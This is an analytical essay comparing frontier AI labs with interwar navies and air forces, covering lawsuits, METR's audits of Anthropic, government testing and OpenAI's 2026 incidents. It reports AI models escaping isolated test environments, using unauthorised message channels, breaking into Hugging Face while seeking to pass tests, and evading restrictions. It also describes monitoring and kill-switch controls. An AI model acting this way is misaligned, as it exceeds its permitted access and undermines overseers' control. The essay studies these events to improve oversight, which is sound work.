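On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five such practices, including letting AI systems improve themselves and trying to build superintelligence.

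Swenson reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems. The plaintiffs also say the threat has forced them to divert resources from other work, an argument that could help them show they have a right to sue.

Much of their evidence comes from the companies. The complaint quotes executives' warnings that AI could cause catastrophic harm, so statements that once had no consequences for a lab may now be used against it in court. In response, the lab's lawyers may ask staff to stop putting warnings in writing, which may make it harder for an engineer who finds a flawed test to leave a record.

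As of November 13, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny. There is no sign that the suit has changed how any lab trains or releases models, though three weeks is very early to expect a change.

A lawsuit has already led an AI lab to pay for something it did. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that a federal judge gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors who accused it of pirating their books to train Claude. Those authors could identify books Anthropic had already copied, and the two sides could agree on a price. The nonprofits, by contrast, want a judge to prevent a disaster that may never happen, and the companies will say that the law was not written for this and that elected politicians should decide.

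An order to stop training new models would at least be easier to enforce than an order to adopt adequate safeguards. Gallo cites Michael Meese's argument that civilian leaders are better at stopping a military innovation than at starting one. That may be true of labs too, since a judge enforcing a halt would only need to know whether a company was still training new models, and wouldn't have to decide which safeguards were adequate. But a halt is the most drastic remedy the plaintiffs could seek, and a judge may be reluctant to order it before Congress has acted. Democrats won back control of Congress days before the suit, and Swenson reports that they have stressed the need to regulate AI.

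## What do outside testers and auditors change?

A judge or director who wants to overrule a lab's managers needs evidence that the managers can't easily dismiss. If an engineer says a safeguard is weak, her manager can reply that he thinks it is strong, and the argument may stop there. If she proposes a test and someone with no stake in the result runs it, the manager has to explain the result. Admiral Lockwood's net test produced this kind of evidence about how deep American torpedoes ran. By then the navy had spent two decades testing much larger claims about how fleets would fight.

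### The navy fights itself

Between 1923 and 1940, the US Navy held 21 exercises called Fleet Problems, usually one a year. It divided its ships into two fleets, gave each a task such as attacking or defending the Panama Canal, and let the admirals fight without live ammunition.

The Chief of Naval Operations, the navy's top officer, chose what to study. The commander of the US Fleet worked out the scenario and usually served as chief umpire. Umpires aboard the ships used written rules to decide how much damage each attack had done. All of them were naval officers, so they were not really outsiders, but an admiral who tried out an idea did not judge the results himself. Afterwards the officers met for a critique, where commanders explained their decisions in front of their juniors, and written reports went to the fleet and the Naval War College.

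In Fleet Problem IX in January 1929, one fleet attacked the Panama Canal and another defended it. Rear Admiral Joseph Reeves, who commanded the attackers' aircraft, wanted to send the new carrier Saratoga on a raid without the battleships. Admiral William Pratt, the attackers' commander, agreed. Saratoga went far to the south with a single cruiser and launched about 70 planes before dawn on January 26. Defending ships had already found the carrier, but the umpires ruled that its planes had destroyed the canal's locks. They also ruled that the defenders sank Saratoga three times later that day.

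Aviators could cite the raid on the locks as evidence for carriers, while their opponents could cite the loss of the carrier. Admiral Henry Wiley, who commanded the US Fleet, still thought battleships would decide a war at sea. The exercise narrowed the argument without settling it. Skeptical officers could no longer doubt that a carrier could reach the canal on its own, so they had to argue that hitting the locks was not worth losing the ship.

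The navy tried carrier raids again the next year in the Caribbean, where planes from the carrier Lexington surprised and disabled Saratoga and a smaller carrier. Officers concluded that the carrier that struck first would probably win. The navy added independent carrier raids to its doctrine, though it still expected battleships to fight the main battle. It helped that Pratt, who had approved the first raid, became Chief of Naval Operations in 1930. The RAF's fighter controllers got similar evidence from its exercises.

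A result could also change nothing if nobody had to act on it. In Fleet Problem XIX, a US Navy exercise in 1938, Ernest King brought the carrier Saratoga close enough to Hawaii to launch a surprise mock air attack on Pearl Harbor. The base was still unprepared for a real one in December 1941.

### When the planners write the rules

An exercise can't sink real ships, so its outcome depends on rules about what would have happened. The people who write those rules can build in the belief the exercise is supposed to test. In American exercises between the wars, umpires tended to count a submarine as sunk once an aircraft or a warship had detected it. Captains learned to stay deep and aim by sound alone, and in 1942 the navy replaced many of them for being too cautious. The enemy was much worse at finding submarines than the rules had implied. The surface officers and aviators who ran the exercises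 probably believed in the rules, but they also had an interest in believing they could beat submarines.

The best-known case of a rigged ruling comes from May 1942, when the Japanese navy rehearsed its attack on Midway as a map game. Masatake Okumiya, an umpire, rolled dice for an attack by American bombers based on the island and ruled that they had scored nine hits and sunk two carriers, Akagi and Kaga. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was running the game, cut the hits to three, which saved Akagi, and later put Kaga back into play. Ugaki was chief of staff to the admiral who had insisted on the operation. In the actual battle in June, the Americans sank both carriers and two others.

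The story comes from a book that Okumiya wrote after the war with Mitsuo Fuchida, whom historians have caught in falsehoods on other subjects. Ugaki also had a better case than the story suggests. In the real battle, the bombers from Midway hit none of the Japanese carriers, and dive bombers from American carriers sank them. His correction of the dice may therefore have been realistic, but it favored his own side, and the planners then had no reason to ask what they would do if they lost two carriers.

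### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

A lab that sets a threshold, designs the test and grades the results is in Ugaki's position. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. The model scored too well on most of the company's tests for the results to rule anything out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold.

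METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in Anthropic's staff survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant anything below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it near zero would have given the same answer. Anthropic told staff in the opening lines that it would use their answers to help rule the threshold in or out, and under one heading it asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". Five people at first gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and reported that they had misread the question or become more pessimistic about the model. One of them never gave a direct answer, but Anthropic counted that person as a no.

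METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put heavy pressure on the five. It agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the evidence in the Risk Report was inadequate. It relied largely on its own tests and on the fact that the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field.

The review had a modest effect. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14. By April 27, METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer and had written a second version of its review assuming it would. Anthropic had already revised a report on sabotage risk in March, while METR was reviewing it. An outsider with access can evidently get a lab to fix a document within weeks. METR also asked for changes to practice: more respondents, neutral wording and an answer option for "very unlikely" (below 1%).

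### Just under a factor of two

In its next Risk Report, in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. METR also read a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two times. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but "about double" would have informed readers better.

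In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, METR accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR published its own assessment the same day. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were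 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

That range is wide, but far more useful than the opinions it replaced. Anthropic's staff, voting with emoji in informal Slack polls, said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They may have been right about their own work, but a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon still has to wait for the computers to run it, and the experiment may fail. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but said this was substantially uncertain.

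Outsiders can check only some of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. It told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", a respectable reason that a safety-minded critic might share. METR published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and admitted that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check. For anyone outside the two organisations, the result is again partly an opinion, though one from people who have seen the data.

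### Five days in November

On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects such acceleration. Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

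The order of events is consistent with METR having pushed Anthropic into this. Anthropic also had more than five days to think about it, since it must have read METR's text before publication to redact it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that METR's Ajeya Cotra had said publicly that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

But METR had worked from Anthropic's own figures, so the company could have reached the same conclusion without help. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5. A company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose such things to investors. The best evidence of whether METR's findings changed the filing would be a draft from before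 Anthropic saw them, and nobody has published one.

Relying on its expectations also let Anthropic avoid saying whether METR was right about July. If it had said its current models met the threshold, people would have asked when its models first met it.

It is unclear how much the announcement will change. In its February report, Anthropic said its Risk Reports would need to be more comprehensive if it became less confident that its model could not automate research. That requires the company to explain more, but there is no public sign yet that it has altered a training run because of the threshold. On the five steps of uptake, Anthropic has clearly received METR's finding and arguably answered it.

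### Governments that run the test

Government testers can check a lab's rating by running the model themselves. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models seemed to have reached the Critical level in OpenAI's framework. They were relying on news of the break-in and the text of the framework. In September, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical. On December 1, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that two versions of Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The institute said the result supported OpenAI's rating.

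The institute ran this test with the models' safeguards off and no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The test is therefore better evidence of what the models can do than of what a criminal could do with the version on sale. It came three months after OpenAI's rating, so it cannot have caused that rating. It is more likely to have an effect later, because OpenAI would now find it harder to lower the rating without explaining why the institute was wrong.

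The US government has had a more direct effect. AI Safety Newsletter's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess its capabilities. OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9, about two weeks after announcing that it was working with the government on the model's cybersecurity risks. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over similar concerns, and Anthropic later released them again. These restrictions were changes of practice, the fourth step, because they determined who could use a model and when. But they came from the government's request for a test, and evidence of what the tests themselves changed is hard to find.

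### Access, publication and money

The testers worked under different conditions. The British institute ran the models it was judging. According to Brinsa, METR assessed Anthropic by studying internal records and interviewing staff, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. The records were the right evidence for a question about the speed of research, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests for them. At OpenAI, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks stress-testing the company's internal monitoring and found new weaknesses in it.

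METR's formal right to publish has improved. When it reviewed the February report, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it did not veto or redact anything. Under terms announced in October, Anthropic gave up the veto and may demand redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks. The looser rules for November's assessment let Anthropic redact anything that was not already public.

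The public saw all of a review that Anthropic could have suppressed, but much less of the evidence behind a more important one. The difference probably has more to do with the reviews' subjects than with the rules, because a survey of 16 people reveals nothing useful to a competitor. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each controlled which of their secrets METR could disclose in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the danger of AI agents acting against their developers. METR said that, except where its report noted otherwise, the companies had held back nothing else important to its conclusions.

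METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, but it did use the company's models for free. It can afford to refuse fees because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR still depends on the labs for access, which donors can't provide. That gives it a reason to soften its criticism, although its review of the February survey suggests that it has not done so.

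METR can publish a finding but can't make Anthropic act on it. US Navy commanders had to defend their actions at the critique after a Fleet Problem exercise, and managers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have to answer an objection in writing by a deadline. A lab could accept a similar duty by promising to respond publicly to each of its evaluators' findings within a month and say what it will change.

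### An auditor who reports to the board

An internal audit team could do some of what METR cannot. These employees check whether the company follows its own rules, and they report to the board instead of to the managers they check. Banks and other large companies have had such teams for decades. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the 12 companies' safety frameworks scored zero for internal audit, though a company may have auditors its framework doesn't mention.

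The strongest reason to have outside testers and auditors is that labs make simple mistakes. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, points out that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap it had previously missed in an automated filter against chemical and biological misuse. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face. Someone with no theory of AI risk could have found either fault by checking every month that the protection was running where the company believed it was.

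Confidentiality is also a smaller problem, because a lab has no reason to redact an auditor's report to its own directors. OpenAI's board learned about ChatGPT from Twitter in 2022. An auditor who attended board meetings could have told the directors that a launch was coming and whether anyone had tested the model. The directors could then have asked the chief executive about it.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out a fuller design for a single project run by the US government. Technical staff who found a dangerous capability would report it to the auditors and the project's leaders at the same time, so a manager could not withhold the finding. A separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint. Congress would give the project's board the legal authority to approve or refuse a new training run. A private lab could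 adopt the same reporting lines immediately, but the lab itself would have to give its board the power over training runs.

Auditors check whether people followed the rules, so a lab with vague rules will usually pass. They may not understand the research well enough to see that a test is unrealistic, and the researchers who do may not want to spend their careers checking other people's work. Auditors are also employees, so a chief executive who sets their pay or can dissolve their team controls much of what they will say. They would not have much independence unless the board appointed the head of audit and set the team's budget.

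An audit team would also need directors willing to act on its findings. Anthropic is better placed than most companies, at least formally. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, and whose members have no financial interest in the company. The founders will control just over half of the votes on most other shareholder matters. If the audit team reported to the directors chosen by the trust, its findings would go to people whose jobs did not depend on the founders.

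Such a team could easily check the invented engineer's complaint. An auditor could look up whether the biology tests for each of the last ten releases included the search tool, and tell the directors how many did. If the lab had promised to include the tool and then dropped it a year later to save ten days, the auditor would find that with the same check.

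## Do accidents change practice where warnings did not?

On June 13, 1917, German bombers raided London in daylight, killing 162 people and injuring 432. They returned on July 7. Four days later the War Cabinet appointed a committee of two, Prime Minister David Lloyd George and the South African general Jan Smuts, to examine air defence and the organisation of the air services. The committee reported on air defence after eight days, according to Alexander, and recommended putting London's fighters and ground defences under one commander. By July 31 Major General E.B. Ashmore, an artilleryman and pilot, held that command.

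Ashmore placed a belt of guns 25 miles east of London with fighters behind it, and improved the telephone lines between ground observers and his headquarters. His defences turned back two raids in August, and the Germans switched to bombing at night. He moved the guns further out and added balloons and more searchlights. In May 1918 the defenders shot down six bombers in one night, and the night raids stopped.

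In 1917, Britain reorganised London's air defences within seven weeks of the first daylight raid, but the danger had been known for years. H.G. Wells had published a novel about air raids in 1908, and German airships had been bombing the city since 1915.

### Why a shock needs a plan

One way militaries change, according to Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff, is through outside shocks, events such as defeats that upset what an organisation takes for granted. After a shock, people who want to carry on as before have to explain why the disaster won't happen again, whereas previously it was the people who wanted a new practice who had to prove that the danger was real.

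But people don't learn from a disaster what to do instead. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon studied how American health and transport policies reached the government's agenda. He argued that a big change usually needs a problem people take seriously, a worked-out proposal and a favourable political moment at the same time. He called this a window, and thought it usually closed quickly. Officials have little time to design anything new, so they tend to use a proposal that already exists. Britain already had guns, fighters and observers in 1917, and mainly needed to put them under one person.

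A ready proposal can also be a bad one. In its second report, in August 1917, the same committee saw "absolutely no limit" to what independent air forces might do in future wars. The Cabinet accepted its advice to create a separate air ministry and a force to bomb Germany. So the raids led to London's air defences, but they also helped to found a service whose chiefs favoured bombers over fighters for much of the next twenty years.

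A shock does not always lead to change. American planners explained away France's defeat in Vietnam, and OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update led mainly to new rules about releases.

### What OpenAI's staff had already seen

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on computers that it meant to isolate from the internet. The models got out, exchanged messages through a channel nobody had authorised, and broke into Hugging Face and part of OpenAI's own research systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The models were mostly looking for ways to pass the test.

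Axios and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) give dates for the signs that came first:

- Late May: an internal team saw an agent using the message channel, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to.
- June 27: a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the message channel. The staff on call decided that they didn't need to stop the test.
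- July 5: after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, the security team opened an incident, blocked one route, rebuilt the service and let testing resume.
- July 8: the agents regained internet access. They began breaking into Hugging Face within days.
- July 19: another alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. The next day it connected the activity to the attack, which Hugging Face had already disclosed.

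People at OpenAI knew about the behaviour about six weeks before the attack, but it is less clear that anyone gave a warning. OpenAI has not said whether the team that noticed the behaviour in May called it dangerous, or whom it told. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message channel or understand its importance. If the team did warn someone, the warning may have failed at the first step of uptake by never reaching the people who could act on it.

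The June alert got further because people read it and made a decision. It came from software, so it was not strictly an internal warning, but the staff on call faced the same choice as a manager who receives one. Their decision may have looked more reasonable then than it does in hindsight, because a test of hacking skill is bound to produce activity that looks suspicious.

OpenAI published two accounts on the same day that differ slightly about the blame. The technical report says only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary says they "should" have, which is an admission that OpenAI made a mistake.

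Outsiders have checked little of this part of the story. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, but METR (2026) says they looked mostly at July 7 to 13. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations of the causes of such incidents, in which outsiders could interview staff. Such interviews could show what the team did with its observation in May.

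### Two pauses

OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It announced these steps on August 18, 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

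OpenAI cited both the accident and the Astra model's test results, but the dates help separate their effects. The two-week pause began in late July (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*), before OpenAI decided on August 7 that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI may have had earlier hints about Astra, and the lab employees' letter about slowing down had also come out in July. Still, the accident was probably the main cause of the first pause.

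OpenAI also had a proposal ready, because its staff had built software to monitor the reasoning that models write out as they work. They were using it on many large training runs and most internal coding, but not on the tests that went wrong. OpenAI later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. The tests had also run without the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. When OpenAI repeated the test with these in place, it found that they could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure.

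In August OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and for all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most serious alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27 the staff on call had let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, whereas under the new rule they would need a reason to let it continue. This is probably the August change that matters most to anyone who gives a warning, although it covers only warnings from the monitoring system. OpenAI said it was also writing clearer rules on when staff should escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

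On September 20, another model escaped its restrictions while training on a search task. It was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. This seems to have done far less harm than the July attack, yet OpenAI's response was broader. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The pause lasted until October 1.

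IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The safety case had also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. Writing these assumptions down probably made the decision to pause easier, because once the model had reached the internet, nobody could argue that the run was still safe for the reasons OpenAI had given.

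OpenAI's next changes went further. In October it described an offline environment for training and testing its frontier models. *Control Room* followed in November. It is a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and it also halts the output if it breaks down. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) had reported that a kill switch failed in September, which would explain why OpenAI wanted one that fails safely.

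By then OpenAI had also introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release. In September it had called full safety cases an aspiration, so we can't tell from the name how rigorous the current ones are.

### Anthropic, and what else the accident was used for

Anthropic also had an accident. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI announced about a week apart that models had left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Meta made a similar disclosure, according to Axios. Anthropic and OpenAI said they were pausing some tests while they added monitoring and other protections.

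Anthropic has said less publicly about its changes than OpenAI has, and we don't know whether its staff foresaw the problem. It said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", but it didn't explain how to recognise such a tension, which makes the statement harder to check. Its clearer commitments, a delay to pre-training for security and an invitation to outside evaluators, became public in the autumn. Dario Amodei cited OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face as one reason he wanted to slow down, so an accident at one lab may have influenced another.

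OpenAI also used the accident to support its policy proposals. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites it as evidence that the whole industry needs stronger safety and security standards, and urges governments to give people who defend computer systems access to advanced AI. In November OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a product for cybersecurity work. The advice may be right, since defenders need good tools. But a company that sells those tools was always likely to favour it, and Kingdon would expect people to use a policy window to promote proposals they already liked.

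### The account that OpenAI did not report

An earlier failure at OpenAI began in June 2025, when its automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed telling the Canadian police, according to The Decoder, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Management decided against it and banned the account.

On February 10, 2026, the account's owner, an 18-year-old, killed her mother and stepbrother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at a local school before taking her own life. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports about 25 people injured. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack.

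In April, Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities, Fortune (2026) reports. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to the broadcaster DW.

The employees were worried about a person rather than a model or a procedure, so this was not quite an internal safety warning. But it followed the same course, in which staff raised a danger and managers responded by applying a rule. OpenAI said the account had not met its threshold for a referral. The Decoder quotes that threshold as a "credible and imminent risk" of serious physical harm to others, while The Standard quotes it as a "credible or imminent plan". The difference could matter a lot, because someone who describes a believable attack but gives no date might meet the second standard and not the first.

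The managers' decision was not obviously unreasonable when they made it. Suppose, to invent a figure, that one in every 1,000 accounts like this belongs to someone who will attack people. Reporting all of them would also refer 999 harmless people to the police, some of them writing fiction or asking for help, and might discourage others from talking about violent thoughts. But a dozen employees had read this account closely enough to argue about it. A lab could give weight to that, for example by requiring a second manager to review any case in which several staff favour a referral.

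OpenAI changed its referral rules after the shooting, so the staff's concern reached the third step of uptake, but only because eight people had died. Outsiders would need to know how many accounts staff have proposed for referral since then, and how many of them managers went on to report, to judge whether practice has changed too.

### How long the repairs held

On July 5, the security team blocked a route the agents had used, but three days later the agents found another. The measures that followed the July attack held for two months, if OpenAI's disclosures are complete. Kahn notes that they may not be, because the research group Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI did not reply to questions about it.

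Each round of repairs was broader than the previous one, and the autumn changes also included a search for failures that had not happened yet. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI set its strongest models to attack the new defences. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. This deliberate testing is the best evidence that OpenAI is doing more than repairing the last fault.

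After the July attack, OpenAI also disclosed dozens of other incidents in which its agents had acted without permission online. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and some of the agents had leaked private images belonging to ChatGPT users. All of these incidents dated from before July 20, so the company might not have learned of some of them if the attack had not forced it to look back.

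We can't yet tell whether the changes will last. The British air defence reform of 1917 is a discouraging example, because by the five-step measure it failed at the last step. By 1922 the government expected no great war for ten years, and it had cut the home defence force to 24 aircraft and withdrawn all of London's anti-aircraft guns and searchlights.

Yet when planners revived Ashmore's scheme that year, the War Office still had in store the 264 guns and 672 searchlights they wanted, though it lacked the men to operate them. Ashmore's wartime deputy, J.F.A. Higgins, had become a senior RAF officer and was among those who pressed Sir Hugh Trenchard for more fighters in 1923. A lab that relaxes its rules can restore them more easily if it has kept the software, the incident reports and the people who remember why it needed those rules.

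People may be the hardest of these to keep. In October OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They told NPR that the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, and that they feared it might retreat from a recent safety commitment. OpenAI denies this, saying it fired them for mishandling sensitive information and has not abandoned the commitment. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, but the dispute could make other employees more cautious about raising the next problem.

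A lab can learn from an accident only if the accident is small enough to recover from. The July attack was a good one to learn from because it was alarming but did limited damage. Some researchers who warn about future models expect the first serious failure to be much worse, so they reject waiting for accidents as a policy.

The repairs also mostly address one kind of danger, models escaping the environments where labs train and test them. OpenAI concedes that "future incidents may not resemble this one". Its 30-minute rule would not help the hypothetical engineer who finds that a biology test ran without a search tool. A missing tool sets off no alarm, so she would still have to persuade somebody to stop.

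## How far does the comparison with armed forces hold?

Most of the reformers in the military research asked for something new, such as a gunnery method or an aircraft carrier. J.F.C. Fuller, for example, wanted the British army to build a new kind of force. Lab dissenters sometimes ask for new things too, such as better monitoring, but many want a delay or a limit, like the engineer who finds a flaw in a biology test and wants her lab to wait two weeks. Military history is less useful for understanding requests of that kind.

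A military reformer can demonstrate a weapon, as William Sims could by pointing to the holes in a target. An engineer at an AI lab who wins a delay to a release has less to show. If she finds nothing wrong, the only visible result is a later release date, and if the delay prevents a disaster, nobody sees the disaster. She also has less time to persuade people. Sims could keep writing for two years because the navy would still need to aim its guns, but a warning about a release loses most of its use on release day.

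### Feedback about everything except disasters

Armies between the world wars had to guess how their doctrine would work, but labs hear from users every day. When an update made GPT-4o too flattering, for example, OpenAI could see within days that it was a mistake.

Rare faults take much longer to appear. By a statistical rule of thumb, if something has not happened in *n* independent tries, one can be about 95% sure only that its chance per try is below 3/*n*. A lab that has finished 50 large training runs without a catastrophe can therefore rule out a risk above about 6% per run, but not one of 2%. Even that assumes the next model will be like the previous ones, which many dissenters doubt. A lab knows roughly as little about the dangers that worry them most as a peacetime army knows about war, and its managers may be more confident because everyday results are good.

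Software companies already have a way to stop a launch over frequent, minor failures. Engineers and executives agree on an "error budget" in advance. If a service is supposed to work 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes a month, and once it exceeds that, the company postpones new features. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsafe at any AUC* that this gives engineers grounds to resist a launch, because the executives accepted the limit before they had a product to ship. Executives can usually override the budget, but they have to explain themselves afterwards. An error budget is no use against catastrophes, since it assumes that some failure is acceptable, but a lab could still copy the practice of agreeing on the limit first.

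### Rivals, shareholders and speed

An AI researcher who loses an argument about safety can join a rival company within weeks, an option that army officers who lost arguments about tanks did not have. Kroll and colleagues note that leading developers do choose companies by how serious they think each one is about safety. Being able to leave gives researchers bargaining power that officers lacked, but it also makes it easier to give up on an argument.

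Staff who move between labs take ideas with them, so rivals learn quickly. The Signal (2025) describes a book by Matthew Tattar of the US Naval War College, who argues that armed forces copy and counter new technology so fast that the advantage of having it first soon disappears. If that is also true of labs, a careful lab would lose less by waiting than the racing argument implies, though its rivals would soon have whatever it was holding back.

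Unlike a regiment, which a government can pay for while it sits idle, a lab loses income when it delays a product, and its bills continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also tells investors in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, which is one of the developments worried employees most want to slow down.

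Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's IPO filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that it contains little about the risks to people other than investors. Ordinary shareholders will have little direct control. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule even the trust that chooses most of the directors. The pressure on Anthropic probably comes more from its need to pay its bills than from its shareholders' votes.

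A bank may therefore be a closer comparison than an army in some ways. Kroll and colleagues describe an internal test at Silicon Valley Bank showing that rising interest rates would reduce the value of its bonds. The risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its depositors withdrew their money. Changing the assumptions was the same evasion as adding an untestable condition to a military theory, but the motive was profit.

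Labs also change their practice in months, whereas a major change in military doctrine may take a generation, though scholars dispute this. A dissenter at a lab who loses an argument over one release can try again at the next, but she and her managers have less time than officers do to find out who is right.

### The critics of the all-tank army

In most of the military cases, junior reformers wanted something new and senior officers resisted. At a frontier lab, executives are usually the ones trying something new, so a dissenter may have more in common with the officers who doubted the tank enthusiasts.

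Some of those doubters were right. In *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation* (2021), an early version of an article published in 2022, Kuo argues that a new way of fighting can make an army weaker. An innovation usually takes money and soldiers from an older capability, so it helps only if it adds more fighting power than it destroys. Kuo thinks the danger is greatest when a service's duties grow while its resources shrink, which he calls a "wicked mismatch". Officers are then tempted to gamble on a radical idea, interpret its trials generously and adopt it before answering its critics.

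After the First World War the British army had a larger empire to police than in 1914, with fewer soldiers and less money. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart argued that it could do more at lower cost with forces made up almost entirely of tanks, which would need little help from infantry or artillery.

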